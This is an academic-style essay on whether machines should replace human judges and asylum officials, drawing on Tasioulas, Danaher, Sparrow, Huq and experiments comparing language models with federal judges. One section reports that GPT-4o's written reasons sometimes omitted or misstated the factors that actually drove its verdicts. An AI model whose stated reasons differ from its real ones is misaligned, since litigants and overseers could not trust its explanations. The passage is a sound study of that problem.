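A litigant who receives reasons can check the decision against the law, appeal if it is wrong, and see that the judge considered her arguments. Tasioulas describes four ways a machine's explanation might be inadequate.

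There may be no explanation, because a company keeps the program secret or because even its engineers do not know how it reached the result. If there is one, it may be so technical that only a specialist could follow it.

An explanation that she can follow may still fail to justify the decision. A program for telling wolves from huskies was usually right, but researchers discovered that it relied on whether there was snow in the picture. A system called Lex Machina predicts the results of American patent cases, apparently better than patent lawyers do, from information such as the names of the judges and law firms. If such a system decided cases, a company might lose because of which lawyers it had hired. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, extends this objection to AI judges in general. Even a system that accurately predicted what a good judge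 would decide would rely on correlations, for example between patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than on the kind of reasons that a valid judgment requires.

Finally, a program may write a good legal justification that played no part in producing its decision. Volokh accepts this and asks only that an AI judge give reasons that support the result. Tasioulas compares such reasons to fool's gold. Suppose an employer rejects an applicant because of her accent and then writes that she lacks experience. Even if she does lack experience, she has a complaint, because that is not why he rejected her.

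### Answerability and reciprocity

Tasioulas thinks the litigant would lose answerability even if engineers solved all these problems, perhaps with an old-fashioned program whose rules anyone can read. Answerability is a decider's standing to take responsibility for a particular decision before the person it affects. A human judge commits herself to following the law, to making her decisions match it, and to this decision as the one the law requires. She can weigh the reasons for and against each commitment, so other people can hold her to it. A program cannot consider whether to commit itself to the law at all.

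Tasioulas believes that answerability is valuable even to people who lose. He points out that litigants may want their day in court when they have little hope of winning. That is weak evidence, since they may want publicity or the chance to confront their opponent.

Someone is always responsible for a machine. Engineers chose its training data, and a minister or court authority decided to use it. Tasioulas calls this "a vitally important point", but he thinks these people have a different kind of responsibility. In the asylum example, the minister can answer to parliament for the model's error rate. But he has never heard of this particular woman, and nobody can tell her that they decided she would be safe at home and explain why.

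This reply is convincing as a description of what is missing, although some human judges cannot provide it either. If the law fixes a minimum sentence, a judge may have to impose it on someone she thinks deserves less. She can explain the law to him, but parliament mostly decided his punishment.

The other loss Tasioulas identifies is reciprocity, the mutual recognition and exercise of rational autonomy between those who decide and those they decide about. The shopkeeper plans her Sundays by the law she expects judges to apply. That law guides the judges too, and both she and they are answerable to it. A trial makes this relationship visible, because each side argues that it kept to the law and the judge gives reasons that show how she took the arguments into account. According to Tasioulas, reciprocity exists among human beings in general and, more specifically, among members of one political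 community. He thinks it has value even when judges sometimes get the law wrong, but may lose all its value if the law is grossly unjust.

### Real judges and the limits of the argument

One objection is that Tasioulas compares machines with ideal judges, while real judges may not know why they reached a decision and may invent the reasons afterwards. He replies that human beings are better placed to interpret one another than to interpret an algorithm, because they share a human nature. He adds that it is at least possible for a human judge to explain herself honestly and answer for what she does, so it makes sense to hope that she will.

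Hope is worth something if the judge has a fair chance of fulfilling it. But a man whose judge skimmed the file and copied the prosecutor's arguments will take little comfort in knowing that she could have done better. The second reply is therefore strongest as a reason to improve courts, for instance by giving judges more time, before replacing judges with machines.

Tasioulas argues that explainability, answerability and reciprocity give a pro tanto reason against machine judges, which other considerations can outweigh. He doesn't say how strong this reason is, and expects its strength to vary with the kind of case. He would need to say more before an asylum office could use his argument to decide whether to accept the additional errors its officials would make.

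The backlogs in India and Brazil make the comparison harder still. Someone who faces a fifteen-year wait for a hearing has no answerable judge to lose, and without a machine's decision she may get no decision at all.

### What Wiggins contributes

Tasioulas objects that machines have no share in human solidarity, but his argument does not rest on Wiggins's account of it. He uses Wiggins for two more limited purposes.

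One task is to explain human worth. In the 2022 essay, Tasioulas discusses Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, whose robot narrator suggests that other people's love makes each person special. He objects that this would leave unloved people without dignity, and asks how love could give anyone value if those who love have no value already. Some religious thinkers answer that God loves everyone equally. Tasioulas asks whether human worth could be explained without God, and cites Wiggins's 2008 lecture in a note.

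Wiggins's account helps with the unloved, because we recognise a stranger in the street as a person whether or not anybody loves her. But a reader who thinks love is too unreliable a basis for dignity might have the same doubt about recognition.

The other purpose is to support the claim that people can interpret a human judge more easily than a machine. For this, Tasioulas cites the passage in *Continuants* about shared human nature. Our shared nature gives us a reason to trust our understanding of other people, but Wiggins was writing about language and interpretation in general. He did not say that anyone who judges us must share our nature.

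Tasioulas makes the remark about solidarity while asking how it would feel to live in a world where machines make such decisions, and he does not build an argument on it. In the same essay he says that solidarity, like mercy, is an important value to which people have no right, whereas Wiggins's solidum is something people may demand. The two men probably mean different things by solidarity.

Others would probably struggle to derive a right to a human judge from the solidum. Its prohibitions on assault and dispossession don't help an asylum applicant whom a machine correctly refuses, and a wrong refusal would deny her safe conduct whether it came from a machine or an official.

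Prison sentences are a more promising case. Locking a man in a cell for ten years would be a terrible assault if no court had ordered it, so perhaps only someone who can recognise him as a person should be able to authorise it. A judge may also hesitate to apply a cruel law because of the resistance to harming people that Wiggins describes, which a machine lacks.

This is an inference from Wiggins, and it supports having a human judge mainly as a safeguard against bad outcomes. If the sentence is fair, the judge's hesitation has not helped the prisoner. To show that he loses something even when the sentence is fair, we would have to add that he is entitled to recognition from whoever decides his case. It is plausible to want such recognition, but Wiggins doesn't include it in the solidum.

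Tasioulas's argument therefore rests mostly on rational autonomy, which a judge could have without being human. If engineers built the kind of artificial person that Howells-Whitaker and Lazar describe, it might be able to commit itself to the law and answer for its decisions. If it could, Tasioulas would need another reason to prefer a human judge.

In his 2022 essay, Tasioulas writes of reciprocity "among fellow citizens", but the asylum applicant is not a citizen of the country deciding her claim. Any reciprocity between her and the official must therefore come from their both being rational agents, or both being human.

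### Language models as judges

When Tasioulas made his argument, he could say that no AI system had passed anything like Volokh's test. He quoted three Stanford authors who called it "nothing more than wishful thinking" to use such systems to promote the rule of law without trials comparing them with human judges. Researchers have since made such comparisons in experiments.

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026; first version January 2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a case that other researchers had given to 31 US federal judges and 91 law students. Each participant acted as an appeal judge at the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. A senior commander had helped troops who committed atrocities, and the participants had to decide whether he could be guilty if he had not specifically directed his help towards their crimes.

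The experimenters varied the precedent and the defendant. Some participants read a precedent that supported the conviction, and others read one that supported overturning it. The defendant was either a remorseful Croat who had worked for reconciliation after the war or an unrepentant Serb who had ridiculed the tribunal. Legally, only the precedent was supposed to matter. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 25 times on each of the four versions.

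GPT-4o followed the precedent regardless of the defendant's character, and the students decided much as it did. When the precedent supported convicting the sympathetic defendant, GPT-4o upheld his conviction in all 25 runs, whereas only about 40% of the judges did. The judges favoured the sympathetic defendant overall, and the precedent had no measurable effect on their decisions in the expected direction.

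Posner and Saran argue that this similarity counts against the model, because nobody thinks that law students are better judges than professionals. That doesn't follow, because students could be better at ignoring an irrelevant fact and worse at most of a judge's other work. They also raise the more interesting possibility that experienced judges bend rules to avoid injustice. But it is hard to see the justice in holding two men to different standards of guilt because one is more likeable, although Posner and Saran note that a judge might take remorse as evidence about what the defendant intended.

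Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, then tested GPT-5 on a more ordinary case. A woman was severely injured in a car that her friend was driving, and a court valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000. Nebraska law allowed her to recover all of it, but Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000. Which law applied depended on where the court sat. A Wyoming court would apply the law of the state where the accident happened, while a South Dakota court would apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which the experimenters took to be the state where both friends lived.

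Sixty-one federal judges had followed the law 52% of the time, close to chance. GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each followed it in all 200 runs. Among older models, GPT-4o followed it 90% of the time and GPT-4.1 only half the time.

The judges may not have been as careless as this suggests. The South Dakota test lets a judge weigh several connections, so some of the decisions counted as errors may have been legitimate. The judges also applied the cap in only 31% of cases, although the experimenters thought the law required it in 46%. Perhaps they thought it unfair to deny a woman with permanent injuries most of her compensation.

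A study of sentencing faces a similar difficulty, because nobody knows the correct sentence. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) used the judges' average sentence as a benchmark, and every model came closer to it than the judges did. This is good evidence that the models are consistent with ordinary practice. But if the usual sentence for an offence is too harsh, a model that reliably gives it will score well while being too harsh every time.

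Language models aren't automatically consistent, although Sunstein wrote that the same algorithm will always treat identical cases identically. Posner and Saran describe an experiment by Andrew Blair-Stanek and Benjamin Van Durme, who asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 which side should win invented disputes. Even at the setting meant to remove randomness, some models gave different answers to the same question in up to half of the cases. GPT-5's perfect record suggests that newer models are more consistent, at least when the question is clear.

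### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The same experiments also test Tasioulas's worry about fool's gold. If changing one fact changes the decisions, but nobody mentions that fact when giving reasons, the reasons are at best incomplete.

The human judges failed this test. The defendant's character influenced their verdicts in the war crimes case, yet none of them mentioned sympathy. Three of the 31 wrote reasons that supported the opposite verdict, although they had only an hour to finish. Posner and Saran found no such contradiction in GPT-4o's 100 decisions.

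But GPT-4o also failed when they changed its instructions. When they told it to assess the trial court's verdict as a legal scholar instead of acting as a judge, the defendant's character now had a statistically significant effect on its answers, and again none of its reasons mentioned the defendant's character. When they told it to take sympathy into account, the precedent no longer had a measurable effect, but 89% of its explanations still cited it. When they asked it to decide the sympathetic defendant's case according to five different legal philosophies, it upheld the conviction every time and changed only the reasons.

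GPT-4.1's results in the car accident case show how a system can be right for the wrong reason. It got every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong. Posner and Saran suspect that it chose the law of the friends' home state regardless of the rules. Tests on South Dakota cases alone would have suggested that it was applying the law perfectly, much as the wolf program seemed to recognise wolves.

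GPT-5 did much better. Its decision changed whenever the relevant law changed and stayed the same when only the characters of the two friends changed, as we would expect if the law determined its decisions. The experiment covers only one fairly simple legal question, and we learn little from it about what happens inside the model. Still, on this question we have better evidence that the law guided GPT-5 than that it guided the judges.

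Some of Tasioulas's factual premises now look weak. A machine can apply the law to a written case at least as accurately as judges do, if the legal question resembles those already tested. Litigants could also read its explanations without technical training, since Posner and Saran found GPT-5's opinions clear and accurate in every case. A machine's written reasons may still not be its real ones, but the same is true of judges, and researchers can test each model for this problem.

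The experiments barely test answerability and reciprocity, which depend on what the judge is rather than how accurately it decides. A perfect score does not show that GPT-5 could commit itself to the law, or take responsibility for a decision before the woman whose compensation it reduced. GPT-4o readily gave reasons for any philosophy, which might suggest that it held none of them, though a good barrister can also argue for positions they don't hold.

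### Decisions that nobody should have to answer for

Tasioulas assumes that it is good for someone to answer for a decision. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that this is not always true. He focuses on tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and the person deciding must sacrifice one of them. For example, a doctor who has time to save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, will fail one of them whatever she does.

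People sometimes cope with tragic choices by persuading themselves that there was no real conflict. Or they make the choice and live with it, often with undeserved guilt and blame. They can also pass the choice to someone else, but then that person suffers instead. Facebook's content moderators, for example, spare other people by looking at horrific material for them. Danaher points out that a machine doesn't suffer, so delegating a tragic choice to one can relieve people of the burden without moving it to anybody else. But this works only if we don't then look for a person to blame.

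He does not recommend this for every hard decision. The system has to be reliable and take the competing obligations into account, and people need to keep making enough difficult choices themselves to stay practised in moral judgement.

The philosopher Ezio Di Nucci objects that delegation does not remove responsibility. If hospital managers let a machine divide their budget between treatments, they chose to do so and remain responsible for the result. Danaher replies with the example of two farmers who can't agree on how to divide a field and ask an arbitrator to do it. Their decision to use an arbitrator may be reasonable, whatever we think of where he draws the line. He also thinks people often shouldn't be held responsible for tragic choices.

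A more practical danger is that officials will call any awkward decision tragic and use a machine to avoid responsibility for it. Danaher wants open discussion beforehand of whether a choice really is tragic, and suggests insurance funds to compensate people if the system causes unexpected harm. But he also thinks an opaque system can sometimes be better because it does not force anyone to spell out the sacrifice, a view Tasioulas rejects.

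Danaher is mainly concerned with the people who make decisions, and Tasioulas with the people they decide about. The 80-year-old patient's daughter may want someone who made the choice to tell her why her father died. A hospital could meet that need and still protect the doctor by promising not to punish her for a reasonable decision. Many of the burdens Danaher describes are therefore reasons to blame people less, and do not require handing the decision to a machine. Danaher's argument is stronger where making the choices is itself wearing people down, as it might in a hospital that makes dozens of them every night.

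The argument about tragic choices doesn't apply to the asylum office as the example describes it. The legal question is whether the woman would be in danger at home, and answering it correctly does not require sacrificing one obligation to another. Sentencing a single mother to prison is closer to a tragic choice, because the judge may have to fail either the victim or the children.

### Juries and machine-written drafts

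In *Commentary on John Tasioulas*, Justice Kristina Stern of the Court of Appeal of New South Wales writes that Tasioulas's analysis supports what many judges already feel about their work. She doubts, however, that the line between replacing judges and assisting them will hold. A court can use machines to help with its cases and still truthfully say that no machine decides them. In Brazil, a system called VICTOR helps filter the appeals that reach the Supreme Federal Court. Some Chinese courts reportedly use a platform called Phoenix that drafts a judgment for the judge to review and sign.

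If a judge knows a litigant's arguments only from a machine's summary, the litigant may lose much of what Tasioulas values, even though a human signed the judgment. This is a serious problem for an argument about full replacement.

Stern adds that the comparison between judges and machines depends on the country. Where a government controls its judges, their published reasons may conceal political loyalty, and an algorithm might look better. But a government that can pressure a judge can probably also influence whoever designs the algorithm.

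Her most challenging example is the jury. Jurors give no reasons and don't have to justify the verdict to the defendant, and nobody can check whether they followed the judge's directions. Yet many people regard trial by jury as the fairest kind of trial. Stern suggests that the real trouble with automated decisions may be "the total absence of the human and moral framework" that people associate with justice, rather than a lack of explanation.

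Tasioulas can answer that jurors are rational agents who can let the law guide them, and he regards the jury as a way of extending reciprocity to ordinary citizens. Juries also decide only part of a case, since a judge explains the law to them and usually passes sentence. Even so, if a verdict can be legitimate when nobody explains it or answers for it individually, then explainability and answerability cannot be essential to every fair decision. The defendant still knows that twelve ordinary people decided his case, and that any of them could one day be in his position.

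## Whether the decider should be an equal

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, whoever makes decisions about others should be open to the same kind of decision. They call this condition role-reversibility. A juror meets it because she could one day be tried herself. They do not want to defend human judgment by claiming that people notice errors that machines miss, because they see machines outperforming human experts more and more often.

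Accuracy cannot satisfy this condition. Suppose the tenants in a block of flats vote to ban loud music after ten. Everyone who voted for the ban has to live with it. If a landlord in another city had imposed the same ban, the tenants would sleep just as well, but they would be obeying his rule instead of their own. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson see verdicts similarly. In a passage quoted in *Rule by Automation* (Sparks and Jayaram, 2022), they write that a decision-maker should be able to say "this decision is an outcome of democracy", one that happens to fall on someone else this time.

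Brennan-Marquez and Henderson remark in an aside that the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. This implies that a judge need not be human but must be vulnerable to judgment. A law allowing people to prosecute machines would not by itself make machines vulnerable. Ten years in prison takes away a large part of a person's life, but a system might lose nothing if its owners switched it off for ten years and restarted it unchanged.

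### Judges who will never be refugees

Asylum law applies only to foreigners, unlike laws against theft, which apply to everybody. An official who decides asylum claims in her own country can therefore never apply for asylum there. If role-reversibility requires that deciders could themselves be subject to the kind of decision they make, neither the official nor the model meets the requirement.

We could relax the condition and require only that the official could have been in the applicant's position, or could be one day. She might have to flee and ask another country for protection, or she could have been born in the applicant's province. But Sparks and Jayaram doubt that the mere possibility of changing places is worth much. They imagine a society that picks its rulers by lottery in childhood and lets them interpret the law as they like for the rest of their lives. Any of the ruled could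 have been a ruler, yet nobody would call the rulers' decisions democratic. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson can reply that role-reversibility comes in degrees, and that this society has little of it. But most judges and officials don't have much of it either, since they keep their posts for decades and mostly decide about people poorer than themselves. Juries satisfy the condition far better, so the argument supports keeping juries but gives only weak support for keeping asylum officials.

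Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, argues that the role-reversibility condition serves further ends, which AI judges might achieve without it. For instance, one reason to make judges live under the law is that they might otherwise tolerate harsh laws that only other people have to bear. A machine has no comfortable position to protect, so it may not need this check, but the minister who sets it up may still need it. For Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, however, being judged by one's equals is part of self-rule itself, so self-rule would be incomplete even if a machine produced all the same benefits.

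In *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (2023), Henderson and Brennan-Marquez argue that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle. UConn School of Law's *Mercy, Justice and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a summary of a lecture by Brennan-Marquez, says only that mercy will be "far harder to automate". It explains that justice is about what people deserve, whereas mercy is undeserved and legal rules can't fully account for it. If an asylum office programmed its model to let one in every hundred refused applicants stay, it would be running a lottery rather than showing mercy.

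But mercy is undeserved, so the applicant cannot complain that the office owed it to her. Asylum law doesn't require it either, since someone in danger has a right to protection. Mercy matters more in sentencing, but even there, whether a defendant receives it depends on which judge he happens to get.

### A life behind the judgment

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow looks for the difference in the life of the person who decides. In *Why machines cannot be moral* (2021), he tells the story of Adam, whose father is in a coma after a car accident. If the doctors do all they can, his father will probably live another ten years in poorer health. If they don't, he will probably die, and his organs could save three people. Adam can't decide, so he asks an app that predicts with great accuracy what a panel of ethicists would advise. He does what it suggests and sleeps well that night.

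Most readers will feel something has gone wrong, even if the advice was good. Sparrow compares Adam with Brian, who uses an app to calculate the cost of a mortgage, and Charles, who lets a mechanic diagnose his car. Nobody thinks Brian or Charles is shallow. Anyone else could do the sum or inspect the engine for them, and if the answer is wrong, they can say they took the best advice available. Adam can't say that, because any remorse he feels will be about his own decision, whatever the app told him.

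Sparrow draws on a fellow Australian philosopher, Raimond Gaita, who holds that a moral problem always belongs to a particular person. The problem has a right answer, and that person cannot make a choice correct by approving of it, but they also cannot hand the problem to someone else. Gaita also thinks that the weight of moral advice depends on who gives it. The same sentence can be profound from someone who has lived through a similar choice and banal on a tea towel. Sparrow concludes that machines have no moral authority, because they have no lives that could show they understand what is at stake, and no faces or voices in which we could tell seriousness from glibness. He struggles to imagine a machine whose life could be ruined by guilt or transformed by forgiveness.

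A demand for accuracy leaves all of this out. But Sparrow's argument covers only part of the asylum decision. Whether a militia still threatens the applicant is a question of fact, and Sparrow accepts that we can hand over such questions. Adam, for example, can properly ask the doctors how ill his father will be. The moral question is how much risk a state may expose the applicant to when the evidence is uncertain. Lawmakers settle much of that in advance, but somebody still has to apply their standard to her.

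Sparrow's view accounts for judges who will never be refugees better than role-reversibility does. He requires only that the judge be someone for whom sending a person back could be a terrible thing to have done, whether or not she has been in the applicant's position. A judge who once refused a man and later learned that the militia had shot him knows something about her work that she couldn't have learned from a manual. But officials seldom find out what happened to the people they refused, and someone who decides forty claims a week may feel very little about any of them.

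Moral authority also differs from the authority to decide. Adam wants advice and can choose whose to take seriously, but the applicant did not choose her official, whose power over her comes from the law rather than from wisdom. She may be entitled to have the law applied correctly without being entitled to have a wise person apply it. Sparrow himself concludes that if machines cannot do ethics, the people who design and use them are doing all of it. By that reasoning, the minister who installs the model has made a moral decision about every applicant. Sparrow thinks this human responsibility may be a strong reason not to use AI where the ethical stakes are high.

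### Freedom from the official

Someone waiting to see an official may care less about whether the two of them could change places than about what the official can do to her. Sparks and Jayaram start from this kind of dependence, and it leads them to defend automation.

Their main source is neo-republicanism, a theory of freedom that the Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to develop. Its standard example is a slave whose kind master never interferes with him. The slave can do as he likes, but only for as long as his master is willing, so he is not free. Neo-republicans call this domination: another agent has uncontrolled power to interfere intentionally with your choices. Pettit suggests testing whether people are free from domination by asking whether they can look one another in the eye without fear or deference.

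Laws reduce domination by controlling what officials may do, but officials still have to apply them. If the police may search anyone on "reasonable suspicion", an officer has considerable freedom to decide whom to search. Pettit thinks such discretion is acceptable if people can contest the decision, there are penalties for abuse, and the officials are trustworthy by local standards. Citizens must also have equal influence over the laws, which must rest on reasons that everyone can accept. Sparks and Jayaram reply that even then, the person being searched is dependent on the officer's will. They suspect that anyone who has been searched this way will agree.

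An automated system has no will, so nobody can be at its mercy in this sense. The applicant might worry that an official will find her too calm, or resent her for correcting his pronunciation of her village, but a model has no moods for her to manage. Sparks and Jayaram add an argument about equality from the political philosopher Niko Kolodny, who sees an advantage in laws that we inherit from earlier generations. We have no social relations with the dead, so being subject to their laws doesn't make them our superiors. Sparks and Jayaram argue that, for the same reason, being subject to a machine's decisions doesn't make it our superior.

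The argument works best for machines like speed cameras, which apply an exact limit that drivers know. It works less well for a model deciding whether an asylum applicant's fear is well founded. The law leaves that phrase vague, and the applicant cannot work out in advance how the model will apply it. She is no longer subject to an official's will, but she still lacks the predictability that neo-republicans also value.

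Sparks and Jayaram are not wholly comfortable with their conclusion. They expect anyone who imagines being sent to prison by a machine to feel uneasy, even if the sentence is just. They trace this feeling to a further kind of role-reversal. When an official evaluates us, we can evaluate him in return, and he is vulnerable to our blame and resentment. In a caste system, people at the bottom are not supposed to blame those at the top, which is part of what makes them unequal. We can criticise an automated system, as we can a faulty lift, but it makes no sense to resent it.

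This explains why an unhelpful bureaucracy is so frustrating. Blaming a clerk who must follow the rules makes as little sense as blaming a machine. It also means that the official the applicant can properly blame is the one who uses his own judgment and so has the most power over her. Sparks and Jayaram say they are not sure how much this matters, since society isn't a marriage and being able to complain may be enough. It may matter little to the applicant, because her resentment will not reach anybody once she is on the plane home.

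### Noise in the asylum courts

The case for automation has figures behind it as well as philosophy. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein use the word "noise" for unwanted variation between people who are judging the same thing. It differs from bias, which is error in one direction. Suppose the right sentence for an offence is four years, and one judge always gives two years while another always gives six. Their average is exactly right, so they have no bias as a group, but every sentence they pass is wrong by two years. The general rule for numerical judgments is:

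average squared error = bias² + noise²

For these two judges the bias is 0 and the noise is 2, so the average squared error is 4. A machine that always gave five years would have no noise and a bias of 1, so its average squared error would be 1. But a machine that always gave seven years would have an error of 9, worse than the judges'. Removing noise helps only if the remaining bias is small enough.

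American asylum courts are a famous example of noise. Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag (2007), in *Refugee Roulette*, analysed government databases that included about 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. For Colombians who applied in Miami between January 2000 and August 2004, one judge's grant rate was 5%, and another judge's in the same building was 88%. The court average was 30%.

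Approval rates might have differed because judges received different cases. To limit this problem, Ramji-Nogales and colleagues compared judges in the same court who were deciding claims from the same country, and left out any judge who had decided fewer than fifty of those claims. Administrators assigned cases to keep workloads even, without regard to merit, so assignment was close to random, with a few exceptions such as cases involving unaccompanied children. Beyond the two judges already described, other judges differed widely too. Half of the Miami judges in the comparison had approval rates for Colombians that differed from the court's average by more than half of that average. Approval rates ranged from 3% to 84% for Indians in San Francisco and from 5% to 96% for Albanians in New York.

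The study does not show which judges were right. Ramji-Nogales and colleagues point out that a judge with an unusually high approval rate might be the fairest in the court. But if the two Miami judges received similar claims, and each claim had a correct answer, we can calculate the minimum number of errors they made between them. Suppose that 30 of every 100 applicants deserved asylum. The strict judge approved only 5, so he wrongly refused at least 25. The generous judge approved 88, so at least 58 of those approvals were wrong. Together they made at least 83 errors in 200 cases. If 60 applicants deserved asylum, the minimums would be 55 and 28, which also add up to 83. Whatever the true share, at least one of the two judges must have been wrong in more than 41% of cases.

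The judges' own lives affected their decisions. Female judges granted asylum in 53.8% of cases and male judges in 37.3%. More of the women had worked for organisations that defend immigrants or poor people, and more of the men for the immigration authorities. The gap remained after the researchers controlled for these earlier careers. Someone who agrees with Sparrow might welcome this as evidence that judges bring their lives to their work, but the applicant has less reason to, because a clerk or a computer assigns her judge.

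The study by Ramji-Nogales and colleagues recommended better training and more independent appeals, not replacing judges with machines. According to Washington University in St. Louis' *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, the immigration law scholar Stephen Legomsky warned against drastic responses and thought we may sometimes have to live with unequal justice. That view was easier to hold while reform still seemed likely to narrow the disparities. Ten years later, the Center for Gender & Refugee Studies' *Recent TRAC Reports Reinforce the Conclusion that Asylum Decision-Making Remains Arbitrary* (2017) reported new data showing that they had persisted.

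Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, object to the argument that machines would be an improvement because human deciders have failings. They think decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. A simpler objection is that the judges' poor record is no evidence of how well a machine would do. Sagun, Şirin and Chen, in *Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions*, used machine learning to predict how American asylum judges would decide. Such a system learns to reproduce the judges' decisions. If engineers trained it on the strict Miami judge's cases, it would consistently refuse nearly everyone. To build a model that is better than the judges, they would need to know which applicants really were in danger, and governments rarely check what happens to people after they return home.

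### Who controls the system

When a machine replaces officials, their power passes to the people who choose its training data and decide how much certainty to require before a claim is accepted. Susienka gives the example of a bank that designs its lending system mainly to avoid bad loans, rather than to judge applicants accurately. The system turns away anyone who looks risky, including some people who would have repaid. A customer who sees only the refusal may take it for an objective finding about her.

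Sparks and Jayaram give two replies to the objection that automated systems are merely tools of human power. First, even a self-interested ruler dominates people less if he has to govern by general rules, because people then know where they stand and don't have to win his favour case by case. Second, a government can put the system under democratic control. Elected representatives would have to introduce it, people would have to be able to contest its decisions, and it could give weight only to factors that everyone can accept as relevant. A public system might meet these conditions, but a private bank's system would not.

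These are good replies when the system judges citizens. But an asylum applicant has no vote, and nobody consulted her about which factors should count. The model may free her from an individual official's whims, but whatever the receiving country does, she is still subject to the power of a state that she has no share in controlling.

Automation can also concentrate power. If a minister wants to halve the number of people who get asylum, he has to persuade, pressure or replace hundreds of officials, and some of them will resist. With the model, he may only have to raise a threshold from 50% to 70%. A harsh threshold affects every applicant, whereas a harsh judge in a court of twenty-four harms only about one in twenty-four. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) makes the related point that machines make it cheaper for a state to use its powers, so requiring it to involve people makes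 those powers harder to use. This is desirable when the state is deporting people, but not when it is protecting them.

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, takes the concern about power seriously but doubts that an individual right to a human decision would help. People already vulnerable to the state would each have to claim the right, and the state could usually get what it wants another way. He would rather break up or redistribute the power directly. Independent audits of the model's settings would protect applicants better than an official who worked for the same minister.

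### Is there a right to a human decision?

Many governments have endorsed some version of this right, but Huq thinks nobody has given a good general justification for it. Susienka lists Huq among its supporters, although Huq argues against it. Huq considers the accuracy of decisions, people's interest in taking part and giving reasons, the quality of the state's reasoning, and the wider effects on society, and argues that none of these supports a general right. He avoids relying on dignity because he thinks the word is useful only once a fuller theory has given it a definite meaning.

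Huq also asks what the right would guarantee. Engineers shape every system that governments use, so a human is always involved somewhere. The right must therefore mean that a person judges the case after the machine has classified it. Huq asks why the timing should matter so much. Tasioulas's idea of answerability offers one reply. An engineer who made her choices before the applicant had left home cannot answer for the decision to refuse this particular woman permission to stay.

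One argument Huq examines is that machines judge people by statistics instead of as individuals. He borrows an example from the philosopher Martin Smith. Your laptop shows a blue screen nine-tenths of the time. While you are out, a friend walks past and sees that it is blue. You may both believe it is blue, but your friend's belief depends on what she saw, while yours would have been the same whatever the screen showed. An applicant might say that the model treats her as you treat the laptop, because it relies only on how often stories like hers are true.

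Huq answers that human deciders rely on generalisations too. He also thinks the difference matters mainly because a penalty that doesn't depend on what someone did gives her no reason to behave well, and deterrence is the state's concern, not the individual's. This second answer seems to overlook the individual's own complaint. If an office refused an honest applicant because most people from her town had lied, she could object for reasons unrelated to deterrence. But her objection would apply equally to an official who refused her for that reason, and it wouldn't apply to a model that examined the details of her account.

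Huq's limits on machines depend on what machines can do. In 2020 he thought they were unsuitable for decisions with an ethical element, which ruled out most trials, and he did not expect this to change in the foreseeable future. Language models have since applied legal rules to written cases more consistently than federal judges did, so at least part of that limit has moved. Any argument for human deciders that relies on machines' technical weaknesses could weaken as machines improve.

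Huq tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human one. The system making the decision would have to meet professional standards and not rely on flawed data. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* presents his view as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them. Huq also suggests that machine decisions might sometimes be better for people's dignity. People who claim welfare benefits often face contempt, and some might prefer to apply without an official looking them over.

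He also describes what can happen when people insist on human judgment. Flint, Michigan, had a machine-learning tool that was very good at predicting which homes had defective water pipes. In 2018, after pressure from residents, the city went back to letting people choose where to dig, and diggers found far fewer dangerous pipes.

### Eighty fewer mistakes

Suppose the officials in the invented asylum office wrongly decide 200 of every 1,000 claims and the model 120. If the office keeps its officials because people should judge people, does it sacrifice 80 applicants in every 1,000 to a principle about who should decide?

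If half of the errors on each side are wrongful refusals, the officials' decisions send 100 people back to danger and the model's send 60, a difference of 40. The officials' other 40 extra errors allow people to stay who would have been safe at home, and those people have not been sacrificed.

Even 40 is a net figure, because the officials and the model may wrongly refuse different people. If there are 30 people whom both would wrongly refuse, switching to the model would prevent 70 wrongful refusals but cause 30 new ones, among people the officials would have accepted.

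Wiggins's limit on aggregation does not forbid the model. He denies that we may take what somebody's life depends on for the sake of a larger total, but nobody refuses the 30 in order to save the 70. The model and the officials are both meant to give the right answer in every case, and when the office chooses between them it doesn't know who will be unlucky. A hospital choosing between two scanners is in a similar position. The better scanner will miss some tumours that the other would have found, and we don't think that the hospital has sacrificed those patients.

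It may even count against the officials. Being judged by a human being is worth something to all 1,000 applicants, but it means that 40 more people are sent back to danger. A defender who argues that 1,000 modest benefits outweigh 40 ruined lives is making the kind of calculation that Wiggins distrusts. The defender can answer that each person is owed a human decider, so there is nothing to add up. But each applicant in danger is also owed safe conduct. The solidum includes that claim but not the claim to a human decider, and it is hard to believe that the claim to a human decider is weightier.

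The office knowingly accepts 40 avoidable disasters in every 1,000 claims, though "sacrifice" still isn't quite the right word, because the officials don't intend anyone to suffer. Societies do accept avoidable deaths for the sake of other goods, for example when they set speed limits. But drivers as a group share both the risk and the convenience of driving fast, whereas here the citizens who value a humane procedure would bear none of the risk.

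The office could leave the choice to the applicants. If 500 of the 1,000 are really in danger, each of those 500 has a 20% chance of a wrongful refusal from the officials and a 12% chance from the model. Some might accept the extra risk to have a human being hear their case. This is sensible if the office owes applicants a human decider, because people can usually give up what others owe them. It wouldn't satisfy Brennan-Marquez and Henderson, who see role-reversibility as part of how a democracy should make decisions, whatever the individual prefers.

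The case changes if the model's errors fall disproportionately on one group. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 applicants speak a minority language that is rare in the training data. The officials are wrong about a fifth of the claims whether or not the applicant speaks this language, but the model is wrong about 45 of the 100 claims from its speakers.

| | Majority (900 claims) | Minority (100 claims) | All errors |
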